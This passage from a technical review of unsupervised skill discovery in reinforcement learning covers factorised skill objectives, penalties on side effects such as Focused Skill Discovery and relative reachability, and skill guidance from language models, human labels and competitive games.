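where y is the object's state, u the robot's and a the action. Contact is often brief, so most pairs of an earlier and a later state in the training data show the object moving, or lying still, by itself. The few pairs that do span a contact may lie far apart in time. Any error about the contact then carries through everything the object does afterwards, and the robot can't correct it until it touches the object again.

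Shen and colleagues keep the encoders and the loss but change how they choose training examples, drawing later states more often from moments when the distance between the robot and the object is close to a set contact distance. In simulation, success at picking up an object and placing it at a goal rose to 57.0%, from 30.5% for the best earlier method. Many other tasks improved only slightly, and pushing got slightly worse. They report an average relative improvement of 19.8% in simulation, but this matches their results only if pushing is left out. With pushing included, the average is 17.8%, and three of the eleven tasks account for most of it.

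Shen and colleagues then moved the trained policies to a real robot that plays air hockey. With their method, the robot hit 12 of 20 goals, compared with 5 for standard contrastive learning and 2 for a version of their method without the emphasis on contact. This shows that the choice of examples can matter a lot when contact is rare. Shen and colleagues have not applied their method to skill discovery, where the encoders of METRA or SUSD could have the same difficulty with rare contact.

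### A real robot with separate controls

*Divide, Discover, Deploy* takes the division further by letting the designer choose a different objective for each variable. METRA's reward suits a robot's position, which can keep changing in one direction, but works less well for variables with a limited range, such as orientation. A discriminator is better for those because it only requires the values to be distinguishable.

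The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot with two state variables, position and rate of turning. Coverage is the standard deviation of the average state across skills. The task required a controller to steer the robot over rough ground to a point up to 15 m away and leave it facing a given direction.

| Objective | Position coverage | Turning coverage | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
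| DIAYN, undivided | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% |
| METRA, undivided | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% |
| DIAYN for each variable, as in DUSDi | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% |
| METRA for each variable | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% |

A controller with a hand-designed walking policy reached 87%. The results varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for the mixed version and 23 for undivided METRA, but they suggest that dividing the skill variable isn't enough alone. METRA reached fewer goals with separate components than without them, and the robot barely left its starting area when trained with DUSDi's objective.

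The mixed method also changes METRA's reward during training. Once the skills align well with their directions, the reward becomes

r = 1 / (1 + σ‖φ(s′) − φ(s) − z‖²),

which is highest when the latent step equals z in both direction and length. The aim is to let an operator set the speed, but the formula also gives z = 0 a meaning that it lacks in METRA and SUSD. With σ = 10, the setting used, a component of 0 earns 1 if its variable stays still and 0.09 if the latent step has length 1. The reward thus discourages changes to a variable that should stay as it is.

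After training in simulation, the skills worked on the real robot without further learning. An operator could set the components by hand to make the robot tilt its body while walking, or turn while crouching. This is the most tangible demonstration of separate control in these experiments, although the evidence is pictures, not measurements of how much the other variables changed. The result also depended on two additions to training. The researchers had to change z several times within an episode, because otherwise the robot settled into its first skill and ignored later commands. They also added a hand-written reward for a safe posture, which cut the share of steps with thigh contact from 4% to 0.03%.

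The method worked poorly when the robot had to move an object. With a 10 kg box in the environment and the box's position and orientation as an extra variable, the robot seldom learned to walk up to the box and push it. When it did push the box, it usually rammed it. Two kinds of exploration bonus did not significantly improve the results. Giving the box's variable its own skill component rewards the agent for changing that variable, but the agent can't get this reward until it touches the box.

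### Who chooses the variables

All five methods need someone to divide the state into variables in advance, or at least an encoder that extracts variables from images, as in one of DUSDi's tests. The division affects the results. In 2D Gunner, SUSD did worse when Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah split the agent's variable into two random halves or merged it with the ammunition. In Multi-Particle, SUSD did better with each agent and its station as one variable than with 20 separate variables, but choosing that grouping requires knowing that the tasks will involve agents using their own stations.

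Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah make the same criticism of DUSDi. They say its designers engineered the variables carefully and left out parts of the state that the tasks didn't need. Shen and colleagues set the contact distance by hand, and in the robot study the user picks both the variables and their objectives. These choices take much less work than writing a reward for every task, but they mean that part of the advantage over DIAYN and METRA comes from information those methods were not given.

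The studies also used few runs. Hu and colleagues used three random seeds per method, as did Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah for their tasks with several variables, and the other three studies used five. If two methods are equally good and each has three runs, there is a 1 in 20 chance that every run of the first will beat every run of the second. With five runs each, the chance is 1 in 252. Results on several tasks add less certainty than they seem to, because the tasks may share skills. In SkiLD, for example, all tasks in an environment reuse the same trained skills, so a lucky set of skills helps on every task. Chance can hardly explain a difference between 0.002 and 0.705 in disentanglement, with standard deviations below 0.04, but it could well account for some of the smaller differences between methods on individual tasks.

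## Penalising side effects on other variables

DUSDi penalises a skill component when its value can be inferred from variables other than its own. An agent can reduce this penalty to zero and still do damage every time it acts. Colaço Carr and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has two state variables: its gripper's position, and whether a cup of coffee on a nearby table has fallen over. Suppose four equally likely skills move the gripper to four different places, and some of them always knock over the cup on the way.

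| Skills that knock over the cup | Information the cup gives about the skill | Average number of side effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0 |
| One | 0.81 bits | 0.25 |
| Two | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Three | 0.81 bits | 0.75 |
| All four | 0 bits | 1 |

If all four skills knock over the cup, a fallen cup doesn't indicate which skill ran, so there is no penalty. The penalty can even encourage damage. When three skills knock over the cup, the agent can avoid the penalty either by correcting all three or by making the fourth knock it over too, which may well be easier.

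### Counting the variables that changed

In Focused Skill Discovery, the method that Colaço Carr and colleagues propose, each skill has a set V of target variables, and the measure of its side effects is

E[number of variables j outside V for which s_Tʲ ≠ s₀ʲ],

where s₀ is the state in which the skill starts and s_T the state in which it ends. For example, a skill for opening a drawer that knocks over a lamp 30% of the time and moves a chair 50% of the time has 0.8 side effects. This number depends only on what the skill itself does, so other skills can't hide the damage by doing the same.

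The method takes the reward of an existing algorithm, applies it to each target variable separately and subtracts a penalty:

r = Σ rᵢ − ℓ(s₀, s), with the sum over the variables i in V.

The penalty ℓ can be any function that is zero when all non-target variables have their starting values and positive otherwise. Colaço Carr and colleagues built focused versions of three algorithms.

| Algorithm | Reward for target variable i | When the penalty applies |
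|---|---|---|
| VIC | log qᵢ(z\|s₀ⁱ, s_Tⁱ) − log p(z) | At the end of the skill |
| DIAYN | log qᵢ(z\|sⁱ) − log p(z) | At every step |
| LSD | (φᵢ(s_Tⁱ) − φᵢ(s₀ⁱ))·z | At the end of the skill |

The paper prints the two states in the LSD reward in the opposite order, which makes no difference because the encoder can learn the opposite sign.

In the experiments, each variable's penalty term is its change divided by the largest change possible for that variable, multiplied by a constant λ. A lamp that goes from on to off therefore has a term of λ, and a robot that ends a tenth of the maximum distance from its starting point has a term of λ/10. The total penalty is the length of the vector of these terms. With λ = 10, the penalty is 10 for one broken lamp, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three, so each further lamp adds less than the one before. The definition of side effects instead counts every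 changed variable as 1, however small the change.

For LSD, λ was 2. For VIC and DIAYN, the main text gives λ as 10, but the appendix gives it as 4. Both of these values exceed 2.77 nats, the maximum reward a skill can get for being recognisable among 16 skills.

### Three small worlds

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the method in three gridworlds, where an agent moves up, down, left or right. One move in ten goes in a wrong direction.

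| World | State variables | Task for the high-level controller |
|---|---|---|
| FourRooms | Position; whether the agent has each of four tools | Collect all the tools and go to the bottom-right corner |
| ForageWorld | Position; amounts of two resources; whether each of three plants is destroyed | Collect two units of each resource and go to the corner without destroying a plant |
| MudWorld | Position; whether the agent is muddy; whether it has the treasure; number of muddy cells | Collect the treasure and go to the corner with fewer than five muddy cells |

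In ForageWorld, the agent destroys a plant by walking over it, and the plant doesn't grow back. In MudWorld, the agent can't collect the treasure without getting muddy. It can wash in a puddle, but it leaves mud on the clean cells it crosses to get there.

Each algorithm learned 16 skills with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every combination of state and action instead of using a neural network. Each focused skill had one target variable. Two skills targeted each tool, resource or treasure, and the remaining 8, 12 or 14 targeted the agent's position. No skill targeted a plant or the mud. The DUSDi versions of VIC and DIAYN used the same assignment of skills to variables, while the ordinary algorithms did not assign skills to variables. DUSDi's objective requires mutual information, so it has no LSD version.

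With the focused skills, the agent learned to fetch an object and return to its starting point, because its position is a non-target variable for these skills. It went around the plants on the way, and in MudWorld it washed after collecting the treasure. DUSDi's resource skills damaged nearby plants, and its treasure skills left the agent muddy. This fits the coffee-cup argument, although the evidence is drawings of sample routes rather than a count of side effects.

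A rough calculation shows why detours are worthwhile. A step alongside a plant has a 1 in 30 chance of landing on it, so with λ = 10 the expected penalty is 0.33 per step. A detour of ten extra steps delays the reward of a focused VIC skill, which reduces that reward by at most 0.27 nats with the discount factor of 0.99 used here.

Colaço Carr and colleagues measured coverage in FourRooms by plotting the fraction of states where a chain of skills could end against the length of the chain, then taking the area under the curve. The table gives the average over ten random starting states.

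| Algorithm | Ordinary skills | Focused skills | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | 0.35 | 1.86 | 5.3 |
| DIAYN | 0.62 | 1.69 | 2.7 |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 | 3.0 |

FourRooms is hard to cover because the agent has all four tools in only one sixteenth of the states. With a skill for each tool, a chain of four skills can collect them all. But DUSDi's skills covered about as many states as the focused skills. Both methods assign skills to tools, so most of the improvement probably comes from that assignment and little from the penalty.

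The penalty mattered more when controllers used the skills to do tasks. A controller received a reward of 1 for complete success and nothing otherwise. Each result is an average over 50 training runs, many more than in the studies of DUSDi, SUSD and SkiLD. Controllers failed with ordinary skills. In FourRooms, which has nothing to damage, DUSDi's skills worked about as well as focused skills. Focused skills were much better in ForageWorld, and in MudWorld only focused skills let a controller do the task at all.

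Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain DUSDi's results. Colaço Carr and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 0.5, and retuning the penalty for ForageWorld and MudWorld brought no improvement. But they used DUSDi's objective with their own tabular algorithms, so the comparison covers the objective and not Hu and colleagues' full neural-network system.

The clearest evidence that the penalty helps comes from varying λ alone. Colaço Carr and colleagues retrained the focused skills for MudWorld with several values of λ, again with 50 runs each. With λ = 0, each skill still had its target but there was no penalty for side effects, and controllers couldn't do the task. Performance generally improved as λ increased, then fell slightly when λ was too large.

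### When the task reward leaves something out

A person who asks an agent to open a drawer may not think to mention that it should leave the lamp undisturbed. To test such cases, Colaço Carr and colleagues trained controllers on an incomplete "proxy" reward and measured their success on the full task. In ForageWorld, the proxy reward was 1 for reaching the corner with the resources, regardless of how many plants the agent had destroyed. In MudWorld, it was 1 for arriving clean with the treasure, regardless of how many cells were muddy.

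Only controllers with focused skills also did well on the full task. Those with ordinary or DUSDi skills optimised the proxy reward in ways that reduced the true reward.

The controllers with focused skills had not learned that plants matter, because their reward did not depend on plants. They could only choose among 16 skills, all trained with a penalty for destroying plants. The protection therefore depends on the designers' decision not to make plants the target of any skill. These skills would be of little use for a later task that required clearing the plants away.

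### Temporary damage

The word "focused" comes from research on planning, in which an algorithm searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. In *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects*, Allen, Katz and colleagues (2020) looked for macro-actions (fixed sequences of actions) that change as few variables as possible. Their planner guided its search by counting the variables that still differed from the goal.

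They used a simulated suitcase lock with ten two-position dials to show why side effects make this count misleading. If each action turns one dial, the count equals the number of actions still needed, so the correlation between the two is 1. The correlation falls to 0.20 if actions turn two dials on average, and to 0.11 if they turn three.

Adding focused macro-actions raised the share of Tower of Hanoi problems the planner solved from 78% to 100%, and cut the average number of states it generated from about 78,400 to 6,400. In the Depot domain, however, the share of problems solved fell from 74% to 60%. Still, these experiments suggest that a high-level controller could benefit from focused skills even when nothing in its environment is fragile.

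Allen and colleagues count only the variables that differ at the end of a macro-action. This suits a Rubik's cube, where moving a piece out of place and back does no harm. But a household robot might unplug a freezer to use the socket and plug it back in hours later. If the state records the plug but not the food, the skill is counted as having no side effects. Focused VIC and focused LSD have the same weakness. Focused DIAYN penalises every step on which the freezer is unplugged, but it also penalises a tool-fetching skill for every step the robot spends away from its starting point.

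None of the three versions penalises damage that occurs after a skill has ended. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks a few steps later. A skill that ended before the vase broke would be penalised for moving it but not for breaking it.

### Worlds that change by themselves

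Krakovna and colleagues studied agents that have a task and receive a penalty for disturbing their surroundings. They split the design of this penalty into two choices, a baseline state and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. Focused Skill Discovery uses the starting state as its baseline. This works in the three gridworlds because only the agent causes changes there.

The starting-state baseline can also encourage an agent to interfere with events it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it touched the sushi. Without a penalty, it usually left the sushi alone. When it was penalised for options lost relative to the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt under either of two measures of lost options, because eaten sushi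 would have counted as a change. An agent learning a focused skill could do the same if the sushi were one of the skill's non-target variables.

One alternative is to compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. This avoids the interference but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a second test, an agent was rewarded for taking a vase off a belt, where it would otherwise have broken. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. To avoid this, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares each action with doing nothing for that one step.

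*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a penalty similar to the focused one in much larger worlds. The agents played SafeLife, a game where patterns of living cells can grow, die or spread. The penalty was roughly the number of cells that differed from their starting state. In worlds where nothing changed by itself, the penalty worked well against side effects, although the agent earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. Skills trained with a start-state penalty could have similar difficulty in a busy room, even if every variable were known.

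### Damage that cannot be undone

The focused penalty depends on how far a variable moves, not on whether the agent can move it back. Pushing a box one square into a corner incurs the same penalty as pushing it one square into the open, if both squares are equally far from where the box started, even though the agent may never get it out of the corner.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore measure how much harder it has become to reach other states, averaged over all states. A box stuck in a corner puts many states out of reach, so it costs more than a box in the open. Turner and colleagues generalised this idea in 2019 with attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of additional reward functions and penalise

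Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s,a) is the most reward of type i that the agent can expect after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. A broken vase reduces every reward that requires a vase. The additional rewards were random, and in one of their gridworlds five were enough to avoid the side effect. In the SafeLife world with random new cells, Turner and colleagues found that a version with a single additional reward caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without a penalty and earned 111% of its reward.

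Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else later. They reward the agent for keeping possible future goals within reach, and weight a goal N steps away by γᴺ. Suppose a later task requires an upright lamp, and γ is 0.99. The goal's weight is 1 if the lamp is still standing, 0.74 if the agent needs 30 steps to stand it up again, and 0 if it is broken. The focused penalty would penalise a fallen lamp and a broken one equally if the state recorded only whether the lamp was upright.

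This reasoning suits skill discovery, where the later tasks are unknown, but the measures require a lot of computation. The exact version of the 2018 measure compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is infeasible beyond gridworlds. The focused penalty needs only the starting state and the current one.

Empowerment would be a poor substitute. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising an agent for losing empowerment but found a weakness like the one in the coffee-cup example. An agent's empowerment can stay the same when it loses access to one state and gains access to another, so it could destroy a vase without penalty.

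### Side effects that a task requires

Some goals can't be reached without changing something else. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. In their approach, the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from taking a shortcut doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. During skill discovery there is no task reward, so only a skill's recognisability or distance reward can offset the penalty.

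In MudWorld, a focused skill can cope with a mild conflict of this kind. When following the treasure skill, the agent gets muddy, washes and takes the penalty for a few muddy cells. If the penalty for unavoidable damage exceeds the reward the skill can earn, the agent may do better by leaving the target alone. Turner and colleagues saw an extreme case in SafeLife, where agents with a very strong penalty stopped moving altogether.

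The designer can also list several targets for one skill, such as the eggs and the pan, so that changes to these variables are not penalised. Colaço Carr and colleagues' definition allows this, but their experiments used one target per skill. Listing several targets also requires the designer to know in advance which variables have to change together.

An older approach measures side effects relative to the size of the intended change. *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) rewards policies with the logarithm of selectivity, the intended feature's share of the total change. A step that changes this feature by 30 and the others by 10 gets the same reward as one that changes them by 3 and 1, so larger intended changes allow larger side effects. Under the focused penalty, a given side effect reduces the reward by the same amount however much the target changes.

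### What the designer has to supply

Bengio and colleagues' agent learned its features together with its policies, though only in toy worlds with a single movable square. Focused Skill Discovery starts from a given list of variables, and the designer also chooses the targets and the weights. If the list has no variable for coffee on the carpet, the agent isn't penalised for spilling it there. With the default weights, destroying a plant incurs the same penalty as moving the robot from one end of the world to the other, although most owners would not value the two equally.

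The choice of targets is especially helpful in these experiments because giving two skills to each tool and none to the plants nearly describes the later tasks. Colaço Carr and colleagues got similar results in FourRooms with 8 or 24 skills instead of 16, but they did not test what happens when the designer gives skills to the wrong variables.

The method has also not yet been tested with neural networks or continuous skills. Colaço Carr and colleagues are confident that it will scale because the original algorithms do, but a penalty can cause problems that those algorithms don't have. A simulated robot with 29 numbers in its state rarely ends a skill with exactly the same joint angles it started with, so even a harmless change of posture would be penalised. A designer would have to decide which of these numbers to ignore.

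SUSD, the closest later method, omits the penalty. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) write that distance-based methods had not yet used a divided state, although Colaço Carr and colleagues had presented their focused version of LSD in August 2025. The evidence for a direct penalty on side effects still comes from the three original gridworlds.

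## Where the missing structure can come from

Focused Skill Discovery relies on a designer to list the state variables and decide which ones each skill may change. Researchers have also tried easier ways to indicate which differences matter. Some hide variables from the discriminator or learn the variables from images, while others guide the agent with recorded motions, written instructions, human labels or the rules of a game. Most of these methods add supervision, and few discourage side effects.

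### Choosing what the discriminator receives

A discriminator that doesn't receive the joint angles can't reward a robot for freezing in a different pose under each skill. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the discriminator's inputs matter. They varied these inputs while using DIAYN's reward to train a four-legged robot with 12 joints to perform 100 skills. To measure coverage, they ran each skill for 20 seconds, divided the range of each number describing the robot's velocity, rotation and tilt into 50 bins, and calculated the average share of bins that the skills entered.

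| What the discriminators receive | Coverage |
|---|---|
| One discriminator: velocity and rotation | 42.9% |
| One discriminator: velocity, rotation and tilt | 49.6% |
| One discriminator: all of these plus joint angles and joint speeds | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators: velocity and rotation; tilt; joints | 58.7% |

When the single discriminator received the joint angles, the reward rose fastest, but most skills only held different poses. With three discriminators, each predicts the skill from its own group of observations, and the reward is the average of the three results. If a robot changes only its pose, only one or two of them predict the skill correctly. The improvement over the best single discriminator is 9.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 18.3%.

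However, all three discriminators predict the same skill number, whereas DUSDi gives each variable its own skill component. Sharing a skill number favours entangled skills. In the corridor with four cells and two lamps, suppose the position and each lamp have their own discriminator. Set A, which changes only the position, scores (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 bits. Set C, which ties the lamps to the cell, scores (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33 bits. The coverage measure can't reveal this problem because it is computed on one number at a time.

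The method needs no demonstrations or labels, but a person has to sort the observations into groups. Cui and colleagues also wrote penalties for collisions, jerky movements and bouncing, so some of the robot's good behaviour comes from ordinary reward design.

### Learning the variables from images

An agent that receives only camera images has no list of variables to sort. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues try to recover one by comparing the effect of each action with what happens when the agent does nothing. Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), assumes that an action affects only a few variables and that the rest change as they would have done anyway. It estimates the ratio

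T(x′|x,a) / T(x′|x,a₀),

where x and x′ are successive images and a₀ means doing nothing. Variables that the action doesn't affect cancel out.

Suppose pressing a desk lamp's power switch turns it on 95% of the time, and it comes on by itself 5% of the time. The light stays warm in colour 98% of the time in either case. The probability of "on and warm" with the press, divided by its probability without the press, is (0.95 × 0.98)/(0.05 × 0.98) = 19. The colour doesn't affect this ratio because the 0.98 cancels. ACF trains a classifier for each action to estimate such ratios as a sum with one term per learned variable, which encourages the encoder to represent power and colour separately.

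Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true variable, though perhaps in a different order or on a different scale. This is stronger than the result for CSF's encoder, which allows learned variables to be mixtures such as x + y. But one condition is that the solution is already sparse, meaning that each action affects at most one learned variable. They conjecture that training leads to such solutions. In image versions of three small games, ACF matched the true controllable variables better than the earlier methods did.

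The assumptions suit a lamp with switches better than a robot arm. When an arm pushes a cup, one motor command moves both the arm and the cup, so neither cancels out of the ratio. The training data must also include such contacts. *Independently Controllable Factors* compared such assumptions to regularisers, which make a hard learning problem manageable by ruling out some solutions.

ACF comes closest to supplying the missing variables without human guidance, since it needs no labels, only an action that does nothing. Even with those variables, an agent would still need an objective such as DUSDi's, or a penalty on side effects, to learn skills that change one variable at a time.

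### Starting from recorded motions

A humanoid with dozens of joints can move its limbs in endless distinguishable ways, few of them useful. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* describes a method, RGSD, that narrows the choice with 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the simulated humanoid takes its first step, an encoder μ learns to map all poses from one recording to the same direction, and poses from different recordings to different directions. The humanoid then receives DIAYN's reward, which with this encoder becomes

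r = C + κ μ(s)·z,

where C and κ are constants. If z is the direction of the running recording, the reward is highest in the poses of that recording, so a reward for being recognisable becomes a reward for imitation. During the same training, the humanoid also practises with random directions, which leads to variations on the recorded motions.

The only recording of sidestepping went to the right, but with RGSD the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts. DIAYN and METRA learned nothing resembling the recordings. In another test, a high-level controller was rewarded for reaching a goal and for keeping to a commanded style. Only the controller using RGSD's skills reliably did both. When it was commanded to move backwards towards a goal in front of the humanoid, the humanoid took a long detour so that it could keep moving backwards. Controllers based on two imitation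 methods often went forwards instead.

The controller gains a choice of style, which involves many joints moving together, but not separate control of the arms and legs. The paper lists walking while punching as a goal for future work. RGSD is also only partly unsupervised, because someone has to choose the recordings, and the skills it finds stay close to them.

### Guidance in words

Written instructions can specify which differences count, even if nobody has recorded the behaviour. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses such instructions to define the distance in the latent alignment objective. A program first turns each state into a sentence. GPT-4 Turbo then describes the state according to the user's instructions, and the distance between two states is the difference in meaning between their descriptions. The output of the state encoder φ may change by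 no more than this distance in a step, so a movement that leaves the description unchanged earns no reward.

In one experiment, a robot arm started far from a cube. The instructions were to describe the distance between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and then to describe only how far the cube had moved. With these instructions, randomly chosen skills moved the cube 0.5 m on average, five times as far as those of the next-best method. But the instructions came close to stating the task (approach the cube, then push it), while the other methods received the full state with no indication that the cube mattered.

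Leaving an object out of the description doesn't protect it. If the instructions mention only the cube, the robot loses no reward by knocking over a lamp. The method also needs the exact state to generate its sentences, so it doesn't work directly from images.

Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, instead use instructions to rule out behaviour. Their method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score:

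r = f(s′) (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z,

where f is 1 in desirable states and 0 in undesirable ones. If the state consists of numbers, a chatbot writes f as a short program, for example one that checks whether the half-cheetah has tilted by more than 90°. If the state is an image, CLIP, a model that compares images with text, judges whether the image is closer to "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over".

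With images as input, METRA's half-cheetah flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. FoG's flipped least often and covered about as much ground. CLIP's score can also capture qualities that are hard to program. Ten people compared videos of humanoids trained with METRA and FoG, and picked FoG's as more "twisted", as the instructions had specified, in 90% of their choices. Training on CLIP's scores alone produced mostly static postures, so in these experiments the score could guide exploration but could not replace it.

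A score of 0 can discourage lasting damage even though it only removes a reward and adds no penalty. Suppose f is 0 while a vase is broken or a lamp is tipped over. A robot that breaks the vase gets no reward for the rest of the episode, whereas one that tips over the lamp and stands it up again loses only a few steps' reward. The focused penalty doesn't distinguish between lasting and temporary damage in this way. However, the instructions still have to mention the vase.

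Multiplying rewards by the score has a flaw like the one in SUSD's weights. A score of 0 cancels negative rewards as well as positive ones, so a half-cheetah could run forwards upright, return upside down without a penalty, and collect the reward for running forwards again. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may produce an unsuitable score, and that scoring single states can miss problems with a whole sequence.

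### Labels from people

*COLLIE* weights METRA's reward in a similar way, but its weights come from short clips that a person labels good, neutral or bad. The weight of a state depends on its distances in the latent space to the nearest bad, neutral and good states, d₀, d₁ and d₂:

w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)).

The weight is 1.58 if these distances are 3, 2 and 1, and 0.42 if they are 1, 2 and 3. A few labels can thus influence the reward across the whole latent space, with no need to train another model.

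Most experiments used 40 clips of 20 states each. In one, an ant was supposed to go north, and its score was the number of safe squares it visited minus the number of unsafe ones. COLLIE scored 1,333 and METRA, which had no guidance, scored −1,426. With only 10 clips, COLLIE averaged 801, but results varied widely between runs. Because a program that knew the rules supplied all the labels, these experiments don't show how well the method works with human judgement.

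COLLIE assumes that states a few steps apart are about equally desirable. This is reasonable for an ant wandering into a forbidden area, but not for accidents. The encoder places a lamp about to fall close to a lamp on the floor, so labelling the fallen lamp "bad" can also lower the weight of the state before the fall. The weight is also always positive, so bad states receive less reward but never a penalty.

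*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* collects more specific information. A person sorts clips into named categories, such as running or jumping, or marks them as irrelevant. A classifier learns from these labels, and part of the skill variable z specifies a category. The agent gets an extra reward when the classifier recognises the requested category. A controller can then request running directly and use the rest of z to choose how to run, although the reward doesn't restrict what else changes in the process.

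The paper compares such labels with preferences, where people choose the better of two clips. In a simulated circular room, the relevant behaviours were trips to different sectors, which numbered from 2 to 16. Skills trained with labels covered the sectors fairly evenly, while those trained with preferences covered them much less well once there were four or more. Choosing the better clip doesn't directly show that a jump is missing from the set.

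In the walking experiments, little of the training was unsupervised. The relevant categories were the later test tasks, and a simulated labeller provided up to 1,400 labels using those tasks' reward functions. The one small test with human labels was in the circular room, where the researchers gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes and obtained similar skills, although they disagreed with the simulated labeller 30% of the time.

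### Skills from competitive games

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* that all such guidance has the same role of supplying behaviours, since mutual information mainly determines which value of z goes with which behaviour. The behaviours come from random exploration in DIAYN, from recorded motions in RGSD, and from competitive games in their own method, GGSD.

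A simulated robot plays against earlier versions of itself at sumo wrestling, fencing, air hockey or boxing. Every ten steps, a high-level controller chooses one of five or six skills, and its only reward comes from the game. The skills are rewarded for success in the game and for being recognisable to a discriminator. The discriminator receives information about the robot's own body but not its opponent, which encourages each skill to keep the same meaning in different situations.

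After training, a person can replace the controller and select skills with a keyboard. Five people, including two of the paper's authors, steered an ant through a maze, used it to push a cube, and steered a humanoid through another maze. The skills received no further training, and the success rate was at least 84% on every task. People could control the position of the robot or the cube by combining skills, although the test did not count side effects.

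The tie between sets A and C in the corridor supports this view, but mutual information can also lead to new behaviour. For example, a robot with eight skills needs the lamps to make its skills distinguishable. Rho and colleagues don't report a run without the mutual-information reward, so their experiments can't separate its contribution from the game's.

Researchers compared GGSD with DIAYN, DADS and METRA by having a language model describe videos of each skill and measuring how much the descriptions differed. GGSD scored about twice as high as the best of the three with the ant and the humanoid, and 28% higher with the robot arm. This is good evidence that the game helps produce behaviour that people can recognise, but different descriptions don't imply that the skills control variables separately.

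GGSD replaces a list of skills with a task, so it is hard to call it unsupervised. The boxing reward includes terms for approaching the opponent, facing it and landing punches, as well as winning. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that the game limits what the robot learns, and that boxing is unlikely to teach it to handle objects with its fingers. The effect of a skill can also depend on the one before it. For example, the humanoid punches harder after leaning back. This gives a player more moves with few keys, but it makes each key less predictable.

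### Discovering skills during a task

Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, also has a task reward, but does not use it to define its skills. One network learns features of the game screen that change as slowly as possible over time and are uncorrelated with one another. For each feature u, the agent learns two skills, one to increase it and one to decrease it, with the reward

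r = u(x′) − u(x), or its negative.

This is like METRA's reward for one latent direction at a time. Slow features tend to distinguish parts of the game that take a long time to travel between. A countdown timer also changes slowly, but the agent can't influence it, so the network must also predict the agent's action from two screens, which favours features the agent can influence. A separate network learns from the game's score when to use a skill and when to choose single actions.

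In an idealised case, slow features separate variables that METRA may mix. Suppose the robot has 101 possible positions and the drawer has 11, and each can move one unit at a time, whatever the other is doing. If the agent moves at random, the nine slowest features (apart from a constant) depend only on the robot's position, and the tenth depends only on the drawer. One skill is then rewarded only for opening the drawer and another only for closing it. An agent that learns fewer than ten features has neither skill, and the separation can break down if the robot has to stand next to the drawer to move it. The agent also isn't penalised for driving around while it opens the drawer.

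The Atari experiments covered ten games that are hard to explore. After 100 million frames, the median score relative to human players was 2.51 times as high with the discovered skills as without them, and the mean was 1.21 times as high. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, skills learned in the first room for climbing down ladders and avoiding enemies also worked in rooms the agent had never visited. In *Private Eye*, one skill took the agent to an object that takes about 600 correct individual actions to reach.

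Wayfarer needs no demonstrations, labels or list of variables. Its skills would have a reward even without the game's score, but the score influences which parts of the game the agent visits, and therefore which features it learns. The experiments show that the skills help the agent explore and earn points, but they don't measure whether a skill can change one object on the screen without changing the others.
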